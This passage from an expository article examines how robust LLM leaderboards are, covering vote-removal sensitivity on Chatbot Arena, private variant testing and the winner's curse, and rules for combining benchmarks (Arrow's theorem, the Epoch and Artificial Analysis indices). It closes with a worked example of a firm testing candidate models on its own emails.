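| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 |
| Vision Arena | Users | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | Users | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 |
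| Search Arena | Users | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | – |
| Top-ten tennis | Match results | 278 | 6 (2.2%) | – |

On Chatbot Arena, removing a single vote was enough to change which models were in the top 10, and the same was true of the top 20. Rankings based on LLM judges were not consistently more or less sensitive to such removals than rankings based on human judges.

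The two models that changed places were both versions of GPT-4, which led the field when the data were collected. The paper contradicts itself about which one was originally first. Both of the removed votes shown there are losses for GPT-4-0125-preview, so removing them can only have raised that model, and GPT-4-1106-preview must have been the original leader.

In one of the two votes, a user who wanted to make an installable Python package preferred Vicuna-13b's answer to that of GPT-4, a much stronger model, although Vicuna-13b's answer broke off before the end. In the other, a student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the answer of Stripedhyena-nous-7b, which mostly suggested projects that had little to do with C++. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which favoured the GPT-4 answer each time. Every model on the list has some strange losses like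 these, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for strong models losing sometimes, so an operator who deleted only these two votes would be favouring GPT-4. If influential votes reveal a problem, such as people voting without reading, the operator should write a filter for that problem and apply it to all the votes.

### How much the worst case proves

Votes lost by accident are unlikely to be the ones whose loss would change the ranking most. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes from Chatbot Arena, about 575 votes, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed a random 0.1%, it kept first place in 97% of trials. On every other dataset, the leader kept first place in every trial with a random 1% removed.

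First place on Chatbot Arena changed hands in 23% of the random trials, which suggests a near-tie, and the formula for influence supports this. A model in that dataset has about 1,800 votes on average. If it had an 80% chance of winning a vote that it lost, removing that vote raises its score by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. Removing two such votes raises the score by less than a point, so the two GPT-4 versions were probably less than a point apart. A lead of one point means winning 50.1% of votes. The finding is good evidence that first place was undecided, but not that two votes could reorder models 50 points apart.

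The percentages also need care, because the more votes a platform collects, the smaller the percentage that can overturn a statistically significant lead. Suppose two models have met 10,000 times. A lead of 196 wins is just large enough to be significant, and removing 196 of the winner's wins (2% of the votes) would erase it. With a million votes, a lead of 1,960 is significant, and removing 0.2% of the votes would erase it.

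Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. A wide gap between the top models would also make the ranking more robust, and some of their results point to that explanation. After they removed all the votes on Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, it took the removal of 38 more votes to change the top-ranked model. After they removed all the votes on the second to fifth models, it took 63. The basketball results are almost as sensitive as the Chatbot Arena votes, even though they involve no careless voters. Expert judges may still make the gaps between models clearer, but a comparison of different datasets can't separate that effect from larger gaps that already existed between the models.

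Confidence intervals make a ranking less sensitive to the removal of a few votes, but they don't eliminate the problem. Under Arena's older rule, all models that share rank 1 form the top group, so the group changes whenever one model joins or leaves it. Removing 29 votes was enough to change the group on Chatbot Arena. On Search Arena, it took only 25, compared with 61 to change the model with the highest score. Any rule with a cut-off has this problem, since some model may be so close to the cut-off that a small change in its score would move it across. Huang and colleagues argue that their check is still useful because the usual intervals assume independent votes from a fixed population, and the same person may vote many times. That is a reason to run the check, but an operator who knows who cast each vote can also use clustered standard errors to account for repeat voters.

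### Adding and reversing votes, and removing models

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the method to added and reversed votes. On the same 57,477 votes, removing 5, reversing 3 or adding 9 was enough to change the top model. Reversing the vote in a close contest takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it has about twice the effect of removing the vote. On MT-bench, changing the top model took 92 removals or 46 reversals, and adding votes did not change it, even when the additions reached 5% of the dataset.

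The number of removals found depends heavily on the search. One search took 5 removals, while Huang and colleagues' took 2. On WebDev Arena, which had 10,501 votes in both studies, the numbers were 179 and 18.

In a second, stricter test, Oyarhoseini and colleagues took two models next to each other in the ranking and counted how many votes would have to change to put the lower one's whole interval above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping their order, and on some datasets changing 5% of the votes wasn't enough. For ranks 22 and 23 on Chatbot Arena, it took 12 reversed votes instead of one. So few votes can move a model that far only if it has few votes of its own. The result therefore probably applies more to thinly tested models in the middle of the list than to the leaders.

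The ranking as a whole was much more stable. After the 30 most damaging reversals, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was still about 0.985, so roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models had changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues describe modern leaderboards as non-robust on this measure too, but the result is somewhat reassuring for readers who want to know whether a model belongs near the top or the bottom.

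Removing a model has wider effects than changing a few votes, because it deletes every vote involving that model, and those votes also helped to rank its opponents. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 of the other models changed rank, one by ten places, and tau fell by 0.03. On MT-bench, removing a model that appeared in 30% of the votes did not change the order of the others.

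These studies change votes after they have been cast, but people can also manipulate a ranking while voting is under way. Researchers have proposed defences such as authentication and limits on how fast one person can vote.

### Private testing before a release

Even if every vote is honest, the operator's choice of which results to publish can distort a leaderboard. Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under false names. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the leaderboard with the score of "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. The version people could download was different. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version and tightened its policy.

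Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported how common private testing was. They combined data on two million battles and 243 models with a sample of battles collected from the site between January and March 2025. In March alone they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all before the release of Llama 4. They found 10 from Google over the whole period and none from academic laboratories. Including the separate leaderboard for vision models, Meta's total was 43. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models.

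A company that tests many variants and releases the one with the best score benefits from the winner's curse. The table shows how much the best score overstates that variant's strength on average if all the variants are equally good. The figures are in points on Arena's scale, calculated for evenly matched opponents of known strength and no ties. Under these conditions, each score's standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes per variant and 6.3 after 3,000.

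| Equal variants tested | Overstatement in standard errors | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. In a second trial, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097.

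They also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but the paper gives inconsistent results: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Part of the gain would be real, because the simulated variants differed in true strength. If a company releases the best of its ten models, users get a better model, so only the part of its higher score that is due to luck is an error in the ranking.

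### Who gets the votes

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the startup Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. More votes make a model's score more precise but not higher, so appearing more often doesn't by itself favour a model. But companies that serve their models through their own systems also receive the users' prompts, which they can use for training. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%.

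Singh and colleagues measured the value of Arena data by training a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge, when the mixture contained no Arena data, and 49.9% when 70% of the mixture came from Arena. The same training helped little on other tasks. ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with Arena's, but a large gain on ArenaHard doesn't show how many points or places a model would gain on the live leaderboard.

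Their third complaint concerns retired models. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. This can bias the ranking because users' prompts change over time. A retired model's score is based on older prompts, and the Bradley–Terry model still uses its battles to link models that never met. If enough of these links disappear, the remaining votes may not connect two groups of models, and scores can't then be compared between the groups.

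### Arena's reply and its current rules

Arena disputed much of this in a published reply. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they build more models. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

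Arena objected that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That is close to the 14 points in the table, and ties would lower the table's figure. An 11-point advantage is small, equivalent to winning about 51.6% of votes against an equal model, but it is enough to change the order of models that are a few points apart.

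One of the factual disputes is mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data and said the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. In the revised paper, those have 8.9% of the data and open-weight models have another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

In an earlier reply, Arena had said that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. Willison answered that this misses the problem, because a company can choose which model to release after seeing the scores, and the public never sees the other scores. He is right that the rule does not prevent selection, and it may make selection harder to detect.

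Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which Arena last updated on April 30, 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | Arena gives the results for unreleased models privately to the company |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Every company may test several, within the limits of Arena's system |
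| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or worse and more expensive than others |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Chances are "typically uniform", with more battles for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The sampling rule has changed. Under an earlier version, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a model was more likely to appear if its score was higher or more uncertain. Arena says its vote weighting keeps the scores unbiased however likely each model is to appear. Weighting can correct for how often each pair of models was compared, but it can't restore the scores of variants that a company withdrew.

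Arena has done more to address the bias from selection. In 2025 it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Its current policy applies a similar label, "preliminary", to any model that Arena first tested anonymously, until the model has enough votes from after its release. How well this works depends on whether the score still includes the old votes. If the best of 27 equally good variants has a score 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones leaves the score about 7 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove the bias.

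New votes don't help when a model has been tuned to please Arena's voters, as Meta's experimental version was, because the voters will still like it. If Arena lists a model before its public release, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the score if the released version is different.

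## Combining several benchmarks into one ranking

Arena can put all its votes on one scale because each is the same kind of comparison. Most other general leaderboards combine several benchmarks that differ in difficulty, size and even units, so the operator needs an aggregation rule. The choice of rule can reverse the order of two models, as the two averages did for Ash and Birch. Under some rules, the order of two models also depends on which other models are on the list.

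### Four rules and their assumptions

The simplest rule is the average score. If sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j and there are n benchmarks,

average score of i = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₙ)/n

The operator can also give the benchmarks different weights. In a plain average, a point on one benchmark counts as much as a point on any other, which is hard to defend if ten points are easy to gain on one and nearly impossible on another.

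A standardized score replaces each raw score with its distance from the average model, in standard deviations:

zᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ − mean score on j) / (standard deviation of the scores on j)

The operator then averages the z-values. This works for benchmarks with different units, but it treats the spread of the models' scores as a measure of how much a point should count. If all the models score nearly the same on a benchmark, standardizing magnifies their differences, including those due to chance.

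The average win rate uses only the order of the models on each benchmark. With m models,

win rate of i = average over all benchmarks of (number of models that i beats)/(m − 1)

This is a form of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on a ballot. A one-item lead on a benchmark counts as much as a 20-point lead.

The fourth rule estimates a latent ability, a single number for each model that best explains all its scores:

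expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The formula comes from item response theory, which was originally a way to compare students who took different exams. NIST's mixed model applies the same idea to individual items. The main assumption is that one ability is enough to describe a model.

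Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 61 on three benchmarks, and model B scores 70, 62 and 63. The operator then adds models C (80, 59, 60) and D (75, 58, 59).

| Rule | A, with only A and B listed | B, with only A and B listed | A, with all four listed | B, with all four listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70.3 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| Average standardized score | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
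| Average win rate | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Latent ability, equal slopes | 1.02 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.62 |

Model A has a higher average score than model B because it leads by 20 points on the first benchmark and trails by only 2 on each of the other two. When only these two models are compared, B has the higher win rate because it wins two of the three benchmarks. Models C and D score between A and B on the first benchmark and below both on the others. When they are included, A wins seven of its nine comparisons and B wins six, so A has the higher win rate even though neither model's scores have changed. Adding C and D also changes the benchmarks' means and standard deviations, which turns B's lead on standardized scores into an exact tie.

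The last row is the average of log(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. It doesn't depend on C and D here, but it can depend on them if the operator estimates the slopes from the data or if some results are missing.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy four modest-sounding conditions. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to leaderboards by treating the benchmarks as voters and the models as candidates. The first condition is then that the rule must produce a ranking for every possible combination of results. Second, if every benchmark puts one model above another, the overall ranking must too. Third, no single benchmark may determine the ranking regardless of the others. Fourth, the order of two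 models must depend only on how the benchmarks order those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The win rate fails the last condition. Pairwise majority satisfies it, because it ranks two models only by which of them more benchmarks favour. B beats A by two benchmarks to one, whether or not C and D are on the list. But pairwise majority doesn't always produce a ranking, because one model can beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first.

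Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such circles in HELM's results on MMLU, with metrics as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and output length. They found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but one circle is easy to find among 23 models and several metrics. The three models in the formal logic example also differed in output length by one byte or less, which few buyers would care about.

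The same data show that adding a model can reverse the order of two others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth by average rank across accuracy, speed and length. Adding Llama 2, the least accurate model, put Claude 3 Opus behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

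### Trying other voting rules

Operators can choose which of Arrow's conditions to give up. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, offer eight voting rules for this purpose. Three of them add up points for each place a system takes:

total = Σ (points for place k × number of tasks on which the system comes k-th)

Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other place. With m systems, Borda gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second and so on down to 0. Dowdall gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so differences near the top count most. Other rules eliminate the weakest systems in rounds or count pairwise majorities. Copeland, for instance, scores each system by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it.

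Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 systems on GLUE and 22 on its successor, SuperGLUE. All five rules they report kept the leader by average score in first place on GLUE, but three produced a different leader on SuperGLUE. The human baseline on GLUE rose by up to 13 places. It came second under the plurality and Dowdall rules because humans were best at several tasks.

To measure how much a ranking depends on which other systems are included, they started with two random systems, added the rest one at a time and counted how often a new system changed the ranking. On GLUE, this happened about eight times per run under Borda, nine under Dowdall and three under Copeland, but never with the average score. Rankings changed less often under minimax, another majority rule, and plurality, but minimax left 21 of the 30 systems tied and plurality left 25.

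The paper also reports low values of Kendall's tau between these rankings and the average, but the values are hard to believe. Borda and the average score put the same seven GLUE systems at the top and the same seven at the bottom, yet the reported tau is 0.41. A tau that low would require the two methods to rank about four-fifths of the pairs within the top, middle and bottom groups in opposite orders.

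### Using the size of the scores

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the average score, because the average uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Those sizes must therefore be comparable, and *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that they may not be if the criteria differ in scale or difficulty. A benchmark with widely spread scores can then almost entirely determine the ranking, as the first one did for A and B.

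Zhang and Hardt test how much rankings depend on such differences in scale. Replacing part of a benchmark's answer key with random answers shrinks the gaps between models but should not change their order on that benchmark. If more than 80% of the first benchmark's key were random, A's 20-point lead would shrink to less than 4 points, and B would have the higher average.

They looked for the changes of this kind that would disturb the ranking most, in seven benchmark collections that average scores. They ran a similar test on eleven collections that use win rates, where the irrelevant change was the addition of weaker models. They then compared each collection's sensitivity with its diversity, which measures how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models:

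diversity = 1 − 12S/(n²(m³ − m))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total over the n tasks and the average rank total. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and near 1 if the orders are unrelated. The rank totals for A, B, C and D are 5, 6, 8 and 11, so S is 21 and diversity is 0.53.

More diverse collections were more sensitive, partly by definition, because no change of scale can reverse an order on which every task agrees. The sensitivities are also worst cases found by a search, like the two votes whose removal changed the leader on Arena. A collection of near-identical tests would be stable, but it would show little more than one of those tests alone. The trade-off between diversity and stability is therefore a better reason to publish the separate scores than to avoid diverse benchmarks. Operators can check their own collections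 with *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

### When majority voting works

Another way out is to drop the requirement that the rule work for every possible combination of results. Gordienko and colleagues describe three conditions, any one of which guarantees that pairwise majority produces a consistent ranking:

- **Single-peaked:** the models can stand in a line, for example by size, so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
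- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric ranks one whole group above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- **Distance-restricted:** no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

The first two also require an odd number of metrics. On questions about human ageing, for example, a later GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed and an earlier GPT-4 on length. The results were single-peaked with the earlier GPT-4 in the middle of the line, and that model beat each of the other two on two of the three metrics.

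Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from HELM. In 46.5% of them, at least one condition held for all 57 subjects. When all the metrics measured accuracy, the results were single-peaked throughout in 99% of cases. But those metrics differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow around the right answer, so they are nearly the same metric. When one accuracy metric was combined with speed and length, the results for a single subject were single-peaked only 40% of the time.

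Majority voting often works even when these conditions fail. In that last group, it gave a consistent ranking 81% of the time. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, but majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40. On another 21, one model beat all the others, although the rest had no consistent ranking. For most of the remaining datasets, the operator could at least produce a shortlist in which each model beat every model outside it.

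Most of the model sets from HELM contained only three to five randomly drawn models, and the conditions held less often in larger sets. So the operator of a leaderboard with 50 models should check for circles directly instead of assuming that any of the conditions holds.

### The uncertainty of a combined score

A combined score inherits the sampling error of every benchmark in it. If the errors are independent, with weights w and standard errors SE,

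SE of the weighted average = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + wₙ²SEₙ²)

Model A scores 20 points above model B on one benchmark and 2 points below it on each of two others, an average lead of 5.3 points. If each difference has a paired standard error of 1.7 points, the standard error of the average is 1.0 and the 95% interval is 3.4 to 7.3, so A is clearly ahead on average across these three benchmarks.

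For a claim about benchmarks in general, the three gaps are a very small sample, with a standard deviation of 12.7. The interval then runs from about −26 to +37, so the data give almost no evidence about which model would do better on average on other benchmarks. The prediction intervals of Neuhof and Benjamini address a similar problem for ranks. Gordienko and colleagues also cite Longjohn and colleagues (2025) on statistical methods for combining performance across tasks.

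### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The calculations above require a score for every model on every benchmark. In practice, some scores are missing because benchmarks are introduced and retired, and few people run new ones on old models. Averaging only the available scores rewards developers for skipping hard tests. If A's developer published only the first result, for example, A's average would be 90. Counting missing scores as zero penalizes models for tests that nobody has run on them.

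The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles missing results with the latent-ability formula. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope in a single fit to the available scores. Epoch AI developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose every slope is 0.1, and two hypothetical models each scored 50% on their only benchmark, Old on an easy one and New on a hard one. Each model's ability then equals its benchmark's difficulty. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, its ability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark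 is therefore 30 points more difficult than the easy one, so New's ability is 30 points higher than Old's.

Now a fourth model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. This result alone would put the two benchmarks only 20 points apart. The new fit puts them roughly 25 points apart, so the gap between Old and New shrinks by about 5 points even though neither model has a new result. Epoch AI's *FAQ* cites the joint fit as the reason a model's ECI can change when its own data have not.

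Scores can also shift because of how Epoch sets the scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which amounts to

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)/(C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

If new data reduced the estimated distance between those two models by 10%, a score of 110 would drop to about 108. Epoch publishes a 90% interval for each other model's position relative to these two.

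The same increase in ECI raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should gain about 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

The fit adjusts for the difficulty of the tests a model took, but not for selective reporting. If a developer publishes only its model's unusually good results, the index will overstate the model's ability. Epoch acknowledges this risk and tries to reduce it by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but it relies on developers' own reports for 14 of the 59 benchmarks, mostly older ones. Epoch also takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort and provider, which can bias the index upward through the winner's curse.

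A single ability score also hides specialization. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate calculation that keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes but estimates ability only from benchmarks in one domain, such as mathematics. In Epoch's example, a model with a general ECI of 155 has a mathematics ECI of 160. Adding more mathematics benchmarks to the index would tend to raise such a model's general score.

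### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs its tests itself and combines them with a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 of its index, from November 2026, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of the nine evaluations, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, a score from head-to-head comparisons like Arena's. To average it with percentages, the company converts it with

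component score = (Elo − 500)/2000, limited to the range 0 to 1

AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, and a gain of 100 Elo points on it adds 0.75 points to the index. A gain of five percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with the same weight, would add the same amount. No statistical method can show that these two gains are equally valuable, so the company had to choose how many Elo points count as one percentage point.

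Elo ratings normally change as new models are added. Artificial Analysis keeps this from changing older models' index scores by freezing each model's rating when it adds the model. The disadvantage, as Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index*, is that outsiders can't always recompute the total from the ratings currently on the site. The difference is often tiny. For example, Mistral Large 4's four category scores average 26.05, and its official total is 26.0.

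The weights matter most when models are close. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis released in September 2026. Fable was better on AA-Briefcase, while Astra led by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moving 5% of the weight from AA-Briefcase to Terminal-Bench would improve Astra's position relative to Fable by at least a third of a point. (Safety indices involve a similar choice, between credit for refusing harmful requests and credit for answering harmless ones.)

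A new version can change scores by far more than that. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August that Claude Opus 5 had scored 63 on version 4.1.1, but a month later the model had 51 on version 4.3. In between, the company dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, added AA-Briefcase and a test on long documents, and replaced two other evaluations. Astra leads Opus 5 by two points on version 4.3, but would seem to trail by ten if its score were compared with Opus 5's old one. VentureBeat reported that top scores also fell with the move to version 4.0, from 73 to 50 or below.

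Even small updates matter for anyone who wants to reproduce a score. Version 4.1.1 brought in new grader models, and scores rose slightly.

### What a rule must state

To recompute a combined ranking, an outsider needs the component scores and six facts about the rule. The two indices handle them differently:

| Fact | Epoch Capabilities Index | Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
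| Benchmarks | 59, with a published list | 9, with versions and numbers of tasks |
| Weights | None set by hand; influence depends on the fitted difficulties and slopes | Fixed, from 5% to 15% per evaluation |
| Scaling | Random guessing becomes 0; the highest possible score becomes 1 if some items are known to be faulty | Percentages, plus the formula for Elo |
| Missing results | The fit uses the scores that exist; a model needs at least four between 10% and 90% after scaling | Up to 30 retries; no published result if persistent failures affect it |
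| Model roster | Can affect every score | Can affect the Elo component until the company freezes it |
| Version | Changes with each new fit, so the date matters | Numbered, with a list of changes |

According to its *Overview*, Epoch AI publishes its code, so others can repeat the fit. Recomputing the weighted average in the Artificial Analysis index takes only a calculator, but checking the underlying scores is harder. Evaluations with private questions or answers made up 45% of version 4.3. The company keeps this material private to stop developers from training for the test, so outsiders can't rerun those evaluations.

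## Choosing a model for a particular use

A buyer who takes the top model on a leaderboard assumes that its lead will carry over to work that is, as MIT News puts it, "similar, but not identical" to what the leaderboard tested. A few hundred items from the buyer's own work are enough for a rough check of that assumption. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the task and the smallest difference in performance that would matter.
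2. Take the leaderboard's confidence set for the best as a shortlist.
3. Check that the leaderboard ran the models roughly as they will run in practice.
4. Test the shortlisted models on items from one's own work.
5. If the test can't separate some of them, decide by price, speed and the kinds of mistakes they make.
6. Repeat the test when the model version changes.

### From a task to a shortlist

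Suppose a firm gets 10,000 customer emails a month and wants a model to send each one to the right department. Redirecting a misrouted email costs about $3 in staff time, so one percentage point of accuracy is worth about $300 a month. The firm decides it wouldn't change models to save less than $600 a month, so its margin is 2 percentage points of accuracy.

Few leaderboards publish a confidence set for the best model, but a buyer can calculate one from item-level results. The set may contain dozens of models, so the buyer first drops those that fail a fixed requirement, such as a rule about where customer data may go. The buyer can also add a cheap model from outside the set, since a simple task such as sorting emails may not require the best model.

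The third step often shows that only part of a leaderboard is relevant. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an equal-weight average of three tests and notes that agents perform differently when answering questions about code, fixing bugs and working in a terminal. A buyer who only needs bug fixes should look at the separate test scores, which the company also publishes.

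For agents, the scaffold needs checking too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) groups public results on SWE-bench Verified by model and scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds ran it. The teams behind the scaffolds also differed in effort, which may explain part of the range. A buyer can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points for a better scaffold, because some pairs of scaffolds swapped rank when the model changed.

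### Testing on 300 items

The firm draws 300 of last year's emails at random, has staff record the right department for each, and runs four shortlisted models with the prompt it plans to use. Each of the other three models disagrees with the leader, Maple, on 42 emails, or 14%. That is a realistic figure: the median for neighbours in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified was 61 of 500 tasks, or 12%, according to Liu and colleagues. The standard error of a gap is then about

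√(0.14/300) = 2.2 points

and the paired 95% interval is about 4 points either side.

| Invented model | Right of 300 | Points behind Maple | 95% interval | Model's price per month | Price plus cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 270 (90%) | – | – | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| Oak | 264 (88%) | 2 | −2.2 to 6.2 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Pine | 258 (86%) | 4 | −0.2 to 8.2 | $300 | $4,500 |
| Rowan | 240 (80%) | 10 | 5.9 to 14.1 | $100 | $6,100 |

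The test rules out Rowan. Even at the low end of its interval, Rowan's extra errors would cost about $1,770 a month, more than the $1,400 the firm would save on price. The test can't distinguish between the other three models. With 300 items, the smallest true gap the firm has an 80% chance of detecting is about 6 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 1,350 items.

The emails are new, so the winner's curse from the leaderboard doesn't affect these scores. Maple's 90% is probably still a little high, though, because it is the best of four scores. If the firm needs Maple's true error rate, for example to plan staffing, it should set aside some emails for a final test of Maple.

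### What a wrong choice costs

An obvious objection is that a test which can't separate three models gives the firm no basis for choosing. But the test mostly fails to separate models when the gap between them is small, and then the wrong choice costs little. Suppose two models have the same price and the firm takes whichever scores higher. If the true gap is δ,

expected loss = δ × Φ(−δ/SE)

where Φ(−δ/SE) is the chance that the worse model scores higher.

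| True gap in points | Chance of choosing the worse model | Expected loss in points | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.32 | $97 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.35 | $106 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.13 | $38 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.02 | $5 |

With two models, the expected loss is at most 0.37 points, or $110 a month, whatever the true gap. This maximum is somewhat higher with more models. Choosing by coin toss would lose half the gap on average, or $900 a month if the gap is 6 points.

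If two models are truly within the firm's 2-point margin, the wrong choice costs at most $600 a month, which the firm has decided is too little to matter. The test doesn't prove that Maple and Oak are that close, since Oak could be 6.2 points worse. But Oak is $1,100 a month cheaper, enough to offset a 3.7-point loss of accuracy. The firm's best estimate is that Oak would save $500 a month after accounting for errors. At the unfavourable end of the interval Oak would cost $760 more, and at the favourable end it would save about $1,760. Oak is a sensible choice on these figures, even though its accuracy relative to Maple is uncertain.

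### Mistakes, speed and new versions

The calculation assumes that every mistake costs the same. Suppose instead that Oak sent three cancellation notices to the spam folder and Maple sent none, and that each such mistake costs $20 rather than $3. At that error rate, Oak would lose 100 notices a month, and the extra $1,700 would wipe out its advantage. But three against none is weak evidence, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. Before paying for Maple, the firm should collect about a hundred more cancellation notices and run both models on them.

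If two models are tied, speed could decide between them for live chat, but it matters little for email. Tied models can also be used together, but this may gain little if they succeed on mostly the same items. The top two systems on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks, and Liu and colleagues found that at least one of them solved 414. Even picking the right system for every task would therefore add only 3.6 percentage points.

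The firm should keep its 300 emails and the models' replies so that it can compare a new model version with the old one on the same items. It should also rerun the test when its own software changes. Three entries on SWE-bench Verified used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with successive versions of one scaffold and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

### MÖVE, a benchmark for the German public sector

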